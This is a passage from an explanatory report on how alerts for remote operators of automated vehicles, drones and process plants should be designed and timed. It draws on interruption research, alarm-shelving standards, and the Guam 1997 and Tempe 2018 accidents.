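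Software that knows a vehicle's speed and distance from a hazard can calculate the time left, which people estimate poorly under pressure. The alert should show the time actually available, not a shorter time meant to hurry the operator. *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Gundappa, Ellsiepen et al., 2024) cites a study in which drivers given five seconds to take over from an automated car reacted faster than drivers given seven, but drove worse.

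The most ambitious alerts suggest an action. *Assessing the Impact of Alerts on the Human Supervisor's Decision-Making Performance* (Al-Hussaini, Guan and colleagues, 2024) describes alerts built for people who direct teams of search-and-rescue robots. The software assesses risks by simulating how the mission might continue, and suggests which tasks to give the robots. Supervisors made better and faster decisions with these alerts, and those with more trust in automation performed better with them. The same trust could be harmful if a suggestion were wrong. When a vehicle requests help because its software cannot interpret a scene, its suggestions about that scene may also be poor. For such cases, Gundappa and colleagues propose that the system list the possible actions with their advantages and problems.

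### Noticing the problem and still choosing wrongly

Gundappa and colleagues recruited 400 people online, with no drone-flying experience required, to test how much an explanation helps. Each person watched ten videos of a simulated drone that got into trouble and requested help. In one, the drone became unstable in strong wind at high altitude, so the right response was to descend, although seeing a mountain might lead people to climb. Icons around the picture showed the altitude, wind speed, battery charge and other readings. After the alert began, people had ten seconds to take in the situation and then seven seconds to choose one of six actions.

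One group heard only beeps. A second group heard a beep and saw the relevant icons highlighted in yellow. A third also heard a spoken sentence, such as "The drone is flying in strong wind at a very high altitude." These were the shares of correct choices:

| Alert | All 20 scenarios | 13 selected scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Beeps only | 48.7% | 48.7% |
| Beep and highlighted icons | 51.3% | 56.9% |
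| Beep, highlighted icons and spoken sentence | 57.3% | 67.6% |

The higher figures come from an analysis that excluded seven scenarios after the results were known. In five of these, the drone had a damaged propeller or camera and an obstacle in its path. The explanation helped many people notice the damage but led them to choose landing, although an icon on the screen showed that landing was impossible there. In the other two, people misunderstood the landing options or did not know how much battery charge they would need.

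Gundappa and colleagues left these scenarios out because they wanted to know whether the alert had directed attention to the right information, and the choice is defensible for that purpose. But a fleet manager cares whether the operator did the right thing, and so needs the figures for all 20 scenarios. Across all 20, the fullest alert raised the share of correct choices by less than nine percentage points, and more than four in ten choices were still wrong. Gundappa and colleagues ran their significance tests only on the 13 selected scenarios, so the evidence for this smaller gain is weaker than the evidence for the larger gain in those 13.

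The interface did not highlight the "no landing" icon or read it aloud, because the icon had not caused the alert. To prevent such failures, Gundappa and colleagues propose also highlighting information that affects the next action. For example, a robotaxi alert about a brake fault should show that the vehicle is in a tunnel with nowhere to pull over. An interface could also grey out impossible actions, if the software has reliable information about them. Training would help too, since these participants had read only short instructions and watched one example.

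Alerts worded as fragments, such as "Strong wind! High altitude!", took about a second less to speak than full sentences, but people responded to them no faster. They were also slightly less accurate with fragments, though that difference could be due to chance. Highlighting each icon only when the voice mentioned it did not help either. People had ten seconds to listen, so fragments might still be better when people must respond within three seconds.

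### Sound, vision and touch

Sound reaches an operator who is looking elsewhere, while a visual alert stays on the screen and can show a location. Gundappa and colleagues cite driving studies in which people reacted faster to flashing icons with a tone than to icons alone, and found warning sounds harder to interpret without something to look at. People generally preferred combined signals, but more kinds of signal also annoyed them more, especially when one was vibration.

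The person must also be able to notice the signal in the conditions of the job. The helicopter pilots carried tablets with an application that could have warned them of the jet 48 seconds before the collision, almost half a minute before the traffic advisory in the jet. But neither pilot was likely to hear or see the warning. The tablets were not connected to the pilots' helmets, and the noise of the helicopter would have drowned out the sound. The screens were probably strapped to the pilots' thighs, below their normal line of sight, and the crew were looking outside through night-vision goggles.

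Alerts can use touch when people's eyes and ears are busy. Wang and colleagues tested a vest with 40 small vibrating motors on 18 people who supervised a simulated car and a simulated drone. Up to three other vehicles converged on the car or drone from different directions, and the vest vibrated at the matching place on the body to show where each one was coming from. A sound marked the start of the danger in every condition, so the vest added only information about direction. Afterwards, people rated their own awareness and workload.

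For the drone, average awareness was 16.0 with screens alone and 21.5 with the vest, whether or not the screens were also on. Across both vehicles, the vest significantly improved awareness without measurably raising workload, though an experiment with 18 people could easily have missed a modest rise.

Oddly, people felt more aware with no picture than with a picture and no vest. Self-ratings may measure confidence as much as knowledge, and Wang and colleagues cite a comparison that found this questionnaire more closely related to confidence. A person who feels three clear taps may be sure of three directions without knowing what is approaching. People also had unlimited time to answer, and they had to report the hazards but not avoid them.

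Directional vibration suits a person responsible for one vehicle, because a tap on the left shoulder can signal danger on the vehicle's left. For an operator with 30 vehicles, the same tap does not identify which vehicle is in danger. The vest could be useful once the operator has opened one vehicle's view and is driving it remotely. Before that, a sound with the vehicle's name and its position marked on the map would help more.

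### Alerts that arrive together

Signals that are clear on their own can be confusing together. In pilot tests, Wang and colleagues found that vibrations sweeping across the vest worked well for a single hazard but confused people when there were several, so they switched to a one-second pulse for each hazard in turn. Spoken alerts are also hard to combine. The full-sentence alerts in the drone experiment lasted four to six seconds, including the opening beep, so three in a row would take 12 to 18 seconds. An interface can speak the most urgent alert and list the others on the screen.

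The system then has to decide which alert is most pressing. Ranking by severity alone can waste time that a less serious danger does not have. Suppose three alerts from the invented fleet arrive at once, and each takes the operator two minutes to resolve:

| Vehicle | Problem | Severity | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Route leads into a flooded underpass | High | 12 minutes |
| B | About to enter a street closed for a race | Medium | 3 minutes |
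| C | About to miss its charging slot | Low | 5 minutes |

An operator who works in order of severity saves vehicle A but reaches B and C too late. If the operator instead starts with the shortest deadline, they finish B after two minutes, C after four and A after six, all in time. If vehicle A had only three minutes left, the operator could save either A or B but not both, and A should come first. A reasonable rule is to take the shortest deadline first unless that would make a more serious alert late. Estimates of the time left will often be wrong, so the rule needs a safety margin that grows with severity.

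The ranking should also take account of work that does not trigger an alert. In the last two minutes before the Potomac collision, the controller was dealing with departures, arrivals and other helicopters, and another airliner called three times before he answered. He was talking to that airliner's crew when the aircraft collided. FAA rules give first priority to separating aircraft and issuing safety alerts, but the controller still has to recognise which conflict is dangerous. A remote operator's interface could apply the same priority by holding back routine calls and requests while a red alert is open, so that the operator does not have to remember which comes first.

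## Choosing when to interrupt, and focused modes

Even a correct, clearly worded alert can do harm if it interrupts the operator during another task. In August 1987, an air traffic controller in Detroit called the crew of a Northwest Airlines jet while they were partway through a checklist. The controller gave them new taxi instructions and warned of possible windshear, a sudden change in the wind. *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) reports that the crew did not return to the checklist after the call. They took off with the flaps in the wrong position, mistook the trouble that followed for windshear, and crashed.

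### What happens during an interruption

Suppose an operator in the invented delivery fleet is guiding vehicle 12 around roadworks when vehicle 7 asks for help. Trafton and Monk's *Task Interruptions* describes what happens next. The interruption lag is the time between the alert and the operator turning to vehicle 7, which may be long enough to finish a command to vehicle 12. The operator then deals with vehicle 7. The resumption lag is the time between finishing that task and taking the first action on vehicle 12, during which the operator has to remember what they were doing and what came next, and see how the traffic has changed. Some tasks are never resumed, and in a study of office workers that Trafton and Monk cite, people returned to an interrupted task on the same day only about 77% of the time.

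The psychologists Erik Altmann and Gregory Trafton explain the resumption lag with a theory called memory for goals. A goal here is an intention, such as sending vehicle 12 left after the cones. Each goal in memory has a level of activation, and the most active goal determines what the person does next. Trafton, Altmann and colleagues (2003), in *Preparing to resume an interrupted task*, give a simplified formula:

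activation = ln(n ÷ √T)

Here n is the number of times the person has called the goal to mind, and T is the time in seconds since they formed it. The theory assumes that each recall takes about a tenth of a second. If the operator concentrates on the goal for one second before switching to vehicle 7, n is 10 and activation is about 2.3. After 30 seconds with vehicle 7, activation has fallen to 0.6. A goal for vehicle 7 that the operator formed five seconds ago and has also recalled ten times has an activation of 1.5. Because the newer goal is more active, the operator tends to carry on with vehicle 7.

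In the theory, a cue on the screen can reverse this by adding activation to the older goal. In this example, a highlighted route for vehicle 12 would have to add more than 0.9, or more than 3.2 if the operator had called the goal to mind only once before switching.

The formula also implies that a goal fades quickly at first and then more slowly. Consistent with this, experiments described by Trafton and Monk found that the resumption lag grew more steeply as interruptions lengthened from 3 to 13 seconds than from 23 to 58. Hodgetts and Jones interrupted people solving simple puzzles and found that complex interruptions also made it harder to resume.

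Trafton and colleagues tested whether people prepare for an interruption. They asked 17 employees of the US Naval Research Laboratory to plan missions for simulated tanks while thinking aloud. The computer switched them to a radar task for about 30 seconds, ten times in each of three 20-minute sessions. Eight people got an eight-second warning, during which they could see the tank screen but not use it, and the other nine got none.

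People with the warning prepared for an average of 13.5 of the 30 interruptions, compared with 3.1 for the others. They more often rehearsed what to do next than what they had just done, and usually referred to something visible on the screen. In the first session, people with the warning resumed about four seconds faster, which is half the length of the eight-second warning. By the second session the difference was no longer significant, because people without a warning had learned to resume faster. Trafton and colleagues think a gap of one or two seconds would work as well as eight, but they did not test this.

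Practice at resuming a task after interruptions may reduce their disruption more than practice at the task itself. In another experiment that Trafton and Monk describe, people had equal experience of the main task but different numbers of interruptions, and only experience of interruptions made them less disruptive. Training for remote operators should therefore include interruptions. Strong visual reminders also helped, mainly in the early sessions. A large red arrow pointing to the last action made resuming easier, but a cursor left in the same place did not.

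### Errors after a few seconds

Even an alert that takes only two or three seconds to check may disrupt an operator's train of thought. *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick, 2014) tested this with 300 students, who repeated seven steps in a fixed order, one for each letter of the word UNRAVEL. Each step required a simple choice about the characters on the screen, such as whether one of them was red or yellow. Nothing on the screen showed which step came next. About every six steps, the students had to type a short code before continuing.

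| Average length of interruption | Steps out of order immediately afterwards | Steps out of order later on |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4 seconds | 5.8% | 1.8% |
| 2.8 seconds | 4.3% | 2.0% |

The students lost their place more often, but when they chose the right step they performed it as accurately as before. They also slowed down little or not at all, so many probably did not realise they had lost their place. After an interruption they were more likely to repeat the last step than to skip one, whereas skipping was more common in uninterrupted work. A remote operator who repeated a step might send a command twice.

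The longer interruption added one error for every 25 interruptions. If all 126 alerts in the invented shift interrupted a procedure and had the same effect, the operator would make about five extra errors. The real figure would probably be lower, because few interfaces hide the user's place so completely. Altmann and colleagues note that earlier studies, many with richer displays, usually found that people resumed more slowly but made no more errors, perhaps because they could tell from the screen where they had been. A checklist that ticks off each completed step would help an operator in the same way.

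Interruptions seem more likely to make operators lose their place in a procedure than to impair their judgement. *Effect of interruption on the decisionmaking process* reports an experiment in which an interruption did not make people's choices worse overall. The participants seem to have remembered part of what they had learned before the interruption and used it afterwards. An operator comparing two routes may therefore tolerate an alert better than one halfway through restarting a vehicle's sensors in a set order.

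### Helping a supervisor catch up

A reminder of the last step is not enough if the situation has changed in the meantime. In *Mitigating Supervisory-level Interruptions in Mission Control Operations*, Scott, Wan and colleagues (2008) tested a recovery tool in a simulated command centre. One person oversaw a team whose drones searched a convoy's route for threats. The tool was a timeline with an icon for each important event, such as the loss of a drone. For most events, selecting the icon showed details on the main map for five seconds.

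Twelve people took part, six of them students in military officer training. Each left the room three times to spend a minute on a puzzle, then resumed charge of the mission. The tool had no significant effect on how soon they acted, how good their decisions were, or how well the convoy fared. Military participants with the tool took an average of 25 seconds longer to act than those without it, while for the others the difference was about one second. Each average comes from only a few people.

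Only two of the twelve participants ever selected an icon. The timeline was on a tablet, and participants found it distracting to look back and forth between it and the wall displays. Most compared the map with their memory of it instead. Half also noted the time when they left, so they could look for newer messages when they came back.

An earlier experiment by Scott's group, in which each person controlled several drones, had more encouraging results. The tool it tested let people select a past event and see the map as it was then, and it helped most when they had missed complex changes. Together, the two studies suggest that a record of changes can help, but that operators will ignore it if they have to look away from their main display. After an interruption, the main map in a fleet interface could automatically mark the vehicles whose state had changed.

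### Four ways to deliver an interruption

McFarlane compared four ways to deliver interruptions and illustrated them with an operator who navigates a drone while eight software agents look for information relevant to its mission. The agents can interrupt immediately, whatever the operator is doing. They can announce that they have something and let the operator decide when to deal with it, which McFarlane calls negotiation. They can send the interruption through an intermediary, such as a program that judges when the operator is free. Or they can interrupt on a fixed schedule, such as every 15 minutes.

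In the experiment, 36 people tried all four methods while playing a video game. They moved stretcher-bearers to catch people jumping from a building, each of whom had to bounce three times to be saved. In each four-and-a-half-minute round, 80 small matching puzzles also arrived. An open puzzle hid the game, which carried on behind it. With negotiation, a brief flash announced each puzzle, and players pressed a key to open or hide the queue. The go-between program held puzzles back while several jumpers were in the air, unless too many puzzles were waiting. The schedule delivered them every 25 seconds.

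| Delivery | Effect on the game | Effect on the puzzles | Possible use in a fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | Fewer rescues than with negotiation | Promptest answers, most mistakes | A vehicle about to hit something |
| When the operator accepts | Most rescues | Later answers, more puzzles left undone | A vehicle that has stopped somewhere safe |
| When software judges the moment right | No significant gain in rescues over interrupting at once | Later answers but fewer mistakes than at once | A request that can wait a few minutes |
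| On a schedule | Fewest rescues | Later answers, more puzzles left undone | Routine reports |

The last column is a suggestion that the experiment did not test. McFarlane recommends negotiation in general, and immediate interruption when small differences in promptness are critical. The puzzles were all equally important and none had a deadline, so the experiment cannot show how people would treat a mixture of urgent and trivial alerts. Puzzles still waiting at the end of a round counted as undone, which put methods that delayed them at a disadvantage.

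Negotiation can let interruptions pile up, which matters more in a fleet than in the game. Some players looked for a gap between jumps, solved one puzzle and returned in time for the next catch. Others could not leave the game while anyone was still in the air, so their puzzles accumulated. They then solved them all at once and did not see new people jump. An operator who worked like the second group would leave vehicles waiting longest when the fleet was busiest.

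A time limit would reduce this risk. The system can let the operator put off an alert until

latest delivery time = deadline − time needed to respond − safety margin

If a vehicle will miss its charging slot in 12 minutes, and the operator needs two minutes to fix the problem plus a three-minute margin, the alert can wait up to seven minutes. After that, it should interrupt.

Batching alerts reduces switching most when many of them can wait. Suppose 90 of the 126 alerts in the invented shift can wait 15 minutes. The operator would then face 36 immediate interruptions and at most 32 batches, or at most 68 switches instead of 126. At 27 seconds per switch, the estimate used earlier for drivers returning to control, that would save about 26 minutes a shift. However, the 90 delayed alerts would wait an average of seven or eight minutes.

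Different methods also suit different people. Seventeen players liked negotiation best, but each of the other methods was the favourite of five to seven people. Players tended to save more jumpers with the method they preferred. Their ratings of their own skill at handling interruptions were not predictive. A fleet could therefore let operators choose how they receive low-urgency messages, but not messages about immediate danger.

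### Letting software judge the moment

Software can deliver alerts at a good moment only if it can tell when the operator is busy. In McFarlane's game it counted the jumpers, but workload in real jobs is harder to measure. Trafton and Monk describe research prototypes that estimate workload from the user's task or pupil size and recommend interrupting between large tasks, when the user has least to remember. In discussing systems that change their level of automation to suit the operator, Cummings and colleagues warn that bodily signals are noisy and vary greatly from person to person. Triggers based on mission phases are simpler, but can fail in situations the designers did not foresee.

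The kind of task matters as well as the amount of work. In *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), drivers of a simulated semi-autonomous car took an average of 2.8 seconds to respond to a takeover request while entering a destination, and 2.5 seconds while doing a visual search. They missed 11 requests while entering a destination and 7 during the search. An operator typing instructions to one vehicle may likewise need more notice than one scanning a map.

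In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) used eye tracking to send a cue only when the operator seemed to have missed something. Their simulation again involved a convoy, three drones and a human commander. If the commander did not look at the relevant part of the map display within three seconds of a critical change, the system showed a message, a change of colour or a blinking box.

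Twenty-five students, most with military training, were each assigned one mission with the cues and one without, but equipment trouble spoiled the cued mission for two of them. The researchers scored each mission mainly on the convoy's remaining health, and also on speed and the reporting of late air strikes. Scores were higher with the cues on average (p = 0.013), but the gain appeared only among people who did the mission without cues first. Those who started with the cues scored about the same both times.

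Practice could produce this pattern even if the cues helped everyone equally. People who got the cues second would have benefited from both the cues and practice. For people who got the cues first, practice from the first mission would have offset the loss of the cues in the second. Jei and colleagues point out that people may instead need some experience before the cues help them. They recommend testing separate groups with and without cues.

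The cues did not significantly change how soon people made their first decision after returning from an interruption. The median time fell from 11 seconds to 7 for complex decisions and rose from 4 to 5 for simple ones.

In interviews, 88% of participants said they had not noticed the cues. Jei and colleagues take this as a sign that the cues were unobtrusive, and suggest that they may have worked unconsciously. A simpler possibility is that participants read the messages but took them for an ordinary part of the display. Some recalled a message about a lost drone and described reassigning other drones in response. The researchers did not test which explanation is right, so the figure is not a reason to make alerts fainter.

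In a fleet, this method spares operators alerts about things they have already seen. But an operator can look at a vehicle without understanding its problem, and a cue on one screen doesn't help someone who is facing another. The three-second wait also makes the method unsuitable for imminent collisions.

### Two precedents from the cockpit

Aviation has long protected certain periods of work from interruption. Since 1981, the FAA's "sterile cockpit" rule has barred airline crews during critical phases of flight from activities not needed to operate the aircraft safely. The critical phases are taxiing, take-off, landing and all other flight below 10,000 feet except cruise. The rule prohibits meals, casual conversation and calls about matters such as galley supplies during these phases.

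The rule was in force when the Northwest crew lost their place in the checklist. It could not have stopped the controller's call, because taxi instructions and windshear warnings are part of operating the aircraft safely. Filtering out trivial messages still leaves important ones that arrive at a bad moment, so the crew also need a reliable way to return to what they were doing. Under the rule, callers must judge what counts as a safety matter, and a flight attendant who is unsure may decide not to call.

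Airliners also hold back minor warnings automatically during take-off. The Airbus A320 family suppresses many cautions from 80 knots until the aircraft reaches about 1,500 feet, and displays "T.O. INHIBIT" to tell the crew. An engine fire still triggers a warning. Stopping at high speed is dangerous because the aircraft may run off the end of the runway, so beyond a speed they calculate beforehand, the crew should normally continue even if an engine fails. Knowing about a minor fault could not improve their decision, but a sudden chime might startle them into stopping needlessly.

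Warnings about a wrong flap setting come earlier, when the crew increase engine power for take-off and can still stop easily. At Detroit that warning never sounded, and the NTSB found that the warning system had no electrical power. Silencing alerts for a period is safe only if the checks before it have worked.

Conditions such as speed and height determine when both precedents start and end, so the crew cannot forget to switch them off. They also cover short periods in which two pilots are attending to the aircraft that the warnings are about. But a fleet operator who concentrates on one vehicle holds back alerts about all the others.

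### A focused mode for fleet operators

No published study appears to have run a controlled test of a focused mode in a fleet-supervision interface. The experiments on interruptions used games, office tasks and small simulations, and the cockpit rules came from experience with aircraft. The design below is therefore a proposal that fleet operators would have to test.

Suppose the operator in the invented fleet is moving vehicle 12 out of a blocked junction by remote control, which usually takes four minutes. An alert about another vehicle should get through if waiting until the operator finishes would make it too late to act. Urgency grades can filter these alerts if they are based on the time left to act as well as severity. Alerts about vehicle 12 should always get through if they affect the manoeuvre. Alerts about failures of the alerting system or the data link should also always get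 through, because otherwise the operator might mistake a breakdown for a quiet period.

The software can reliably detect when an operator takes remote control, so it can start the focused mode automatically without estimating how busy the operator is. Operators should also be able to start the mode by hand for work the software cannot detect, such as a telephone call with the police. Either way, the screen should show that the mode is on and how many alerts are waiting. A silent count helps the operator decide whether to finish quickly, though some people may find a rising number distracting.

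A focused mode should end when the operator hands control back to the vehicle. It also needs a time limit, in case the task takes too long or the operator forgets to end a mode they started by hand. If the mode ended abruptly in the middle of a manoeuvre, however, the operator would receive all the waiting alerts when they were least able to deal with them. With a six-minute limit, the system could ask at five minutes whether the operator needs longer, and transfer the waiting alerts to a colleague if nobody answers.

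Afterwards, the operator needs a short summary on the main display. It should list the alerts that still need action in order of time left, merge those that share a cause, and separately show what changed and then returned to normal. If the operator interrupted another task to help vehicle 12, the summary should also show the last completed step in that task and the next one. Trafton and Monk's evidence favours an obvious marker for this over a subtle one.

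While an operator focuses on one vehicle, someone else has to watch the other 29. Suppose five operators supervise 30 vehicles each. If one enters focused mode and the other four share that operator's vehicles, each has 37 or 38, an increase of 25%. If two are in focused mode at once, the remaining three have 50 each, an increase of 67%. If every operator spends 10% of an eight-hour shift in focused mode, at independent times, two or more will be in it at once for about 8% of the shift, or 39 minutes. The overlap would probably be larger in practice, because fog or a closed road can cause trouble for many vehicles at the same time.

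A fleet could limit how many operators use the mode at once, keep a spare operator for busy periods, or have vehicles slow down when fewer operators are watching. The colleague who takes over the vehicles also needs to confirm the handover. If the software only reassigns them on a screen, the first operator may assume someone is watching when the second has not noticed the change.

An operator working alone on a night shift has nobody to hand over to. Focused mode can delay messages but cannot replace the missing supervision, so it must still let through alerts about anything that could become dangerous before the task ends, even if this means more interruptions.

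### When too little happens

Delaying or batching alerts creates longer quiet periods, which can also harm attention. Cummings and colleagues describe military operations as long spells of inactivity followed by bursts in which operators must quickly make sense of a new situation. *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, by Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, cites an air traffic control study in which people who reported high boredom reacted more slowly and performed worse. Another study found that planning errors made up a larger share of controllers' mistakes when traffic was light.

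Mkrtchyan and colleagues tested whether sounds could keep supervisors attentive. The idea came from an earlier experiment in which the second-best performer was distracted about 45% of the time but switched attention to and from the task in a regular cycle. To prompt a similar cycle, the researchers programmed a doorbell-like chime to sound more often in some periods than in others. The chimes did not signal events.

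Nine students each supervised four simulated vehicles in two four-hour sessions, one with the chimes and one without. Each session required only about five minutes of work. Participants could talk, eat, and use laptops and phones, but not make calls. The chimes did not significantly change how participants divided their attention or how well they performed, and average scores were slightly lower with them. Some participants found it confusing to hear a prompt when they were already watching the screen.

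The students were unusually attentive, so the experiment was a weak test of whether chimes help bored people. They were distracted only 12% of the time, compared with 44% in the earlier experiment, and spent about 35 minutes per session interacting with the system instead of the required five. A $250 prize for the best performer may have helped keep them attentive.

Only the most distracted participant's attention rose and fell with the chimes. He scored above the group's average with them and below it without them. But his score was lower with the chimes than without, possibly because the session with chimes was his first. A result from one person, picked out after the experiment, is at most a reason to repeat the experiment with easily distracted people.

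Boredom is a poor reason to keep needless alerts. A chime that requires no action is a nuisance alert, and operators may learn to discount it along with the real ones. Mkrtchyan and colleagues suggest investigating alerts that depend on the operator's behaviour, such as how they interact with the system. These alerts could leave attentive operators undisturbed.

Useful work may be a better remedy, although this experiment did not test it. If an audit cut the invented fleet's load from 126 alerts a shift to 40, operators would wait 12 minutes on average between alerts. They could fill some of that time with short tasks, such as checking a vehicle's planned route or reviewing a past request, if they can drop these tasks at any point without having to remember where they stopped.

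## Muting, shelving and inhibiting alerts

A focused mode ends when the operator finishes the task. Most other ways of quieting an alert have no natural end, so a setting someone chose to get through a difficult week can still apply years later. Muting also differs from deleting an alert after an audit, because the people who mute it usually still think the danger warrants an alert.

### From acknowledging to disabling

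Process plants have worked out these methods in the most detail. OPC Foundation's *Alarm model* is part of an open standard that lets control systems from different makers exchange alarms. The international edition, IEC's *OPC unified architecture* (2026), follows the alarm-management standards IEC 62682 and ISA-18.2. The table below uses this model for acknowledging, silencing and shelving. Its other entries, and its advice on who should use each method, are partly suggestions for fleets.

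| Method | What the operator still sees | When the alert returns | Who should set it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge | The alert, marked as seen | At the next occurrence, or after a set time if the fault persists | Operator |
| Pause the sound | The alert, still waiting for acknowledgement | When the pause ends | Operator |
| Shelve | An entry on a separate list | After a set time, or at the next occurrence | Operator, up to a maximum time |
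| Raise the threshold | Only alerts with stronger evidence | When someone lowers the threshold | Engineers, after testing it on the log |
| Inhibit by condition | Nothing on the main display while the condition holds | When the condition ends | Engineers, after a review |
| Disable | Nothing | When someone switches it back on | Maintenance staff, with a manager's approval |

The first two methods, silencing and acknowledging, can rank in either order. In the OPC model, silencing is the weaker step because it leaves the alarm unacknowledged, while acknowledging an alarm also stops its sound. But if a pause in sound also covers alerts that have not started yet, a new danger can appear on the screen silently, which is riskier than acknowledging one known alert.

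An operator can acknowledge an alarm and then forget it. The OPC model therefore has an optional timer that raises the alarm and its sound again if the fault has not cleared. The model can also count the repeats, and a control system could use that count to increase the alarm's priority.

The OPC Foundation's *ShelvedStateMachineType* describes two kinds of shelving. In timed shelving, the operator hides an alarm for a fixed period, however often it switches on and off. An operator might use this for a few minutes on an alarm that sounds more than ten times a minute. One-shot shelving hides an alarm until the fault clears, which suits a low-level alarm on a deliberately emptied tank.

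The standard also suggests one-shot shelving for a reading that jumps between "high" and "very high", because the alarm then stays on continuously. But an operator who shelves the alarm when the reading is high will get no new signal when it becomes very high. A separate alarm for the higher limit, which nobody can shelve, can prevent this.

Raising a threshold leaves even less trace than shelving an alert, because events that score just below the new threshold don't appear even on a list. In the invented delivery fleet, moving from the sensitive setting to the strict one hides about 0.9 real dangers per shift, and the only change on the operator's screen is that fewer alerts appear. The interface should at least display which setting is in use.

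Inhibiting an alert under a set condition works well if the condition is a good sign that the alert is useless, as with a low-level alarm on an empty tank. If the condition also covers real dangers, people can miss alerts they need, as when the airliner's crew over the Potomac did not get the cockpit instruction.

The names of these methods vary between suppliers. SINTEF's Norwegian *YA 711 principles for alarm systems design* uses "filtering" for making an alarm unavailable everywhere in the system, and "suppression" for removing it from the main displays but keeping it at a more detailed level. A buyer who reads that a product "suppresses" nuisance alerts should ask where an operator can still find them.

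Responsibility for muting varies too. According to the OPC Foundation, operators generally shelve alarms, maintenance staff take them out of service, and automatic systems suppress them. By contrast, WinCC OA's *Alarm shelving and suppression*, a manual for control-room software, describes a single permission that covers all three actions as well as acknowledging alarms. This is convenient when operators are busy, but it lets anyone who can acknowledge an alarm also take it out of service. The software records who did so, though the record is more useful to investigators than to the next operator.

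### Why operators need a way to mute

exida's *Alarm Shelving Relieve the Symptoms of Nuisance Alarms* reports that, despite these risks, the plant standards ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 both now require control systems to offer shelving. exida presents shelving as a controlled way to remove a nuisance alarm from view until someone fixes the underlying problem.

Suppose dirt on one camera makes vehicle 9 in the invented fleet raise a false obstacle alert every two minutes. That adds 240 alerts to the usual 126 in a shift and cuts precision from 4.5% to 1.6%. An operator who cannot shelve the alert may turn down the volume, acknowledge alerts without looking, or ignore obstacle alerts altogether. Each of these responses also makes alerts from the other 29 vehicles less effective. It is hard to find out how often operators do these things, because turning down the volume leaves no entry in the log.

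If the operator can shelve just that alert for half an hour at a time, it returns about 16 times in the shift instead of 240, and precision recovers to 4.0%. Alerts from the other vehicles are unaffected. Vehicle 9 still needs protection, because the operator could miss a real obstacle while the alert is shelved. The interface could slow the vehicle down during that time or prompt the operator to send it back to the depot.

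Shelving should be easier than the unsafe alternatives. If it requires a form and a supervisor's signature, an operator who gets an alert every two minutes will probably turn down the volume instead. The stronger methods can require more paperwork because engineers use them rarely and have time to think.

### The altitude warning at Guam

In the worst known case of muting, which paperwork did not prevent, an aviation authority switched off almost all of a safety warning to stop nuisance alerts. The minimum safe altitude warning compares an aircraft's height with a prescribed minimum and alerts air traffic controllers, who can then warn the crew. On Guam, a US island in the western Pacific, it originally covered everything within 55 nautical miles of the radar.

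In March 1993, FAA technicians prepared software that inhibited the warning within 54 nautical miles, leaving it active only in a one-mile-wide ring just beyond that, 3.6% of the original area. According to the NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), staff at Guam, the FAA's regional office and its technical centre reportedly agreed to this until they found a better answer to the nuisance alerts, though nobody could produce a record of the agreement.

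NTSB's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain* (2000) describes what happened to the temporary measure:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 1995 | The inhibited version goes into use |
| July 1995 | An FAA evaluation notes the inhibition as an "informational" item, which requires no correction |
| April 1996 | A new software version keeps the same setting |
| April 1997 | A second evaluation does not mention it |
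| 6 August 1997 | Korean Air flight 801 crashes |
| 23 August 1997 | The FAA restores the full warning after adjusting its settings |

Flight 801, a Boeing 747 with 254 people aboard, was approaching Guam at night through rain showers. The part of the airport's landing system that guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service, so the crew had to descend in steps, using their distance from a radio beacon. The captain descended too early. The aircraft hit a hill about three miles from the airport, and 228 people died.

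FAA staff and investigators later ran the flight through the warning system with its original settings. An alert would have sounded and appeared on the approach controllers' display about 64 seconds before impact, when the aircraft was at 1,700 feet. The crew had already switched to the airport tower's radio frequency, and the tower had no working radar display. An approach controller would therefore have had to tell the tower controller, who would then have had to tell the crew.

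The NTSB concluded that 64 seconds was enough time for the two controllers and the crew to act. Its analysis of the flight data supports that view, because the aircraft would probably have cleared the hill by about 450 feet if the crew had begun to climb 12 seconds before impact. The controllers and crew could therefore have taken about 50 seconds between them before the climb began.

That conclusion still assumes that everyone would have responded. The approach controller should have been watching the flight but was not. A separate system at the same facility displayed a silent warning from about six seconds before the crash until at least 23 seconds after it, and the controller did not notice. The inhibited system also had an audible alarm, so it would have had a better chance of getting attention. The crew received warnings too. When a cockpit voice warning called out "sink rate", the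 first officer replied "sink rate okay".

According to the NTSB, the probable cause was that the captain did not brief or fly the approach properly and the first officer and flight engineer did not monitor him effectively. The agency listed the captain's fatigue and the airline's inadequate training as contributing to these failures. The FAA's inhibition of the warning and its failure to manage the system contributed to the accident.

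The nuisance alerts were a problem. Even after the FAA adjusted the settings and restored the warning, controllers got about 18 nuisance alerts a day, or one every 80 minutes. But they could evidently work with that many, and the FAA made the adjustment within 17 days of the crash, when the temporary measure had been in use for two and a half years.

### The one-second delay at Tempe

The muting in Uber's test car lasted only one second at a time. On the evening of 18 March 2018, the car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at about 44 mph, with one employee supervising from the driver's seat. It struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road.

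NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that when Uber's software detected an emergency that required hard braking, it held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber called this "action suppression" and had introduced it because false detections could make the car brake or swerve violently. The company relied on the operator to take over if the danger was real, but the car did not alert the operator when the suppression began.

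| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Approaches at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian, but the software classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | The software predicts a collision and begins the one-second suppression | Still looking down |
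| 1 | Suppression continues | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Suppression ends, an alert sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph | Turns the steering wheel |

The only warning about the pedestrian reached the operator 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to respond. She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. An alert at the start of the suppression would have come only a second earlier than the warning did, and the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop from 44 mph even with the brakes fully on.

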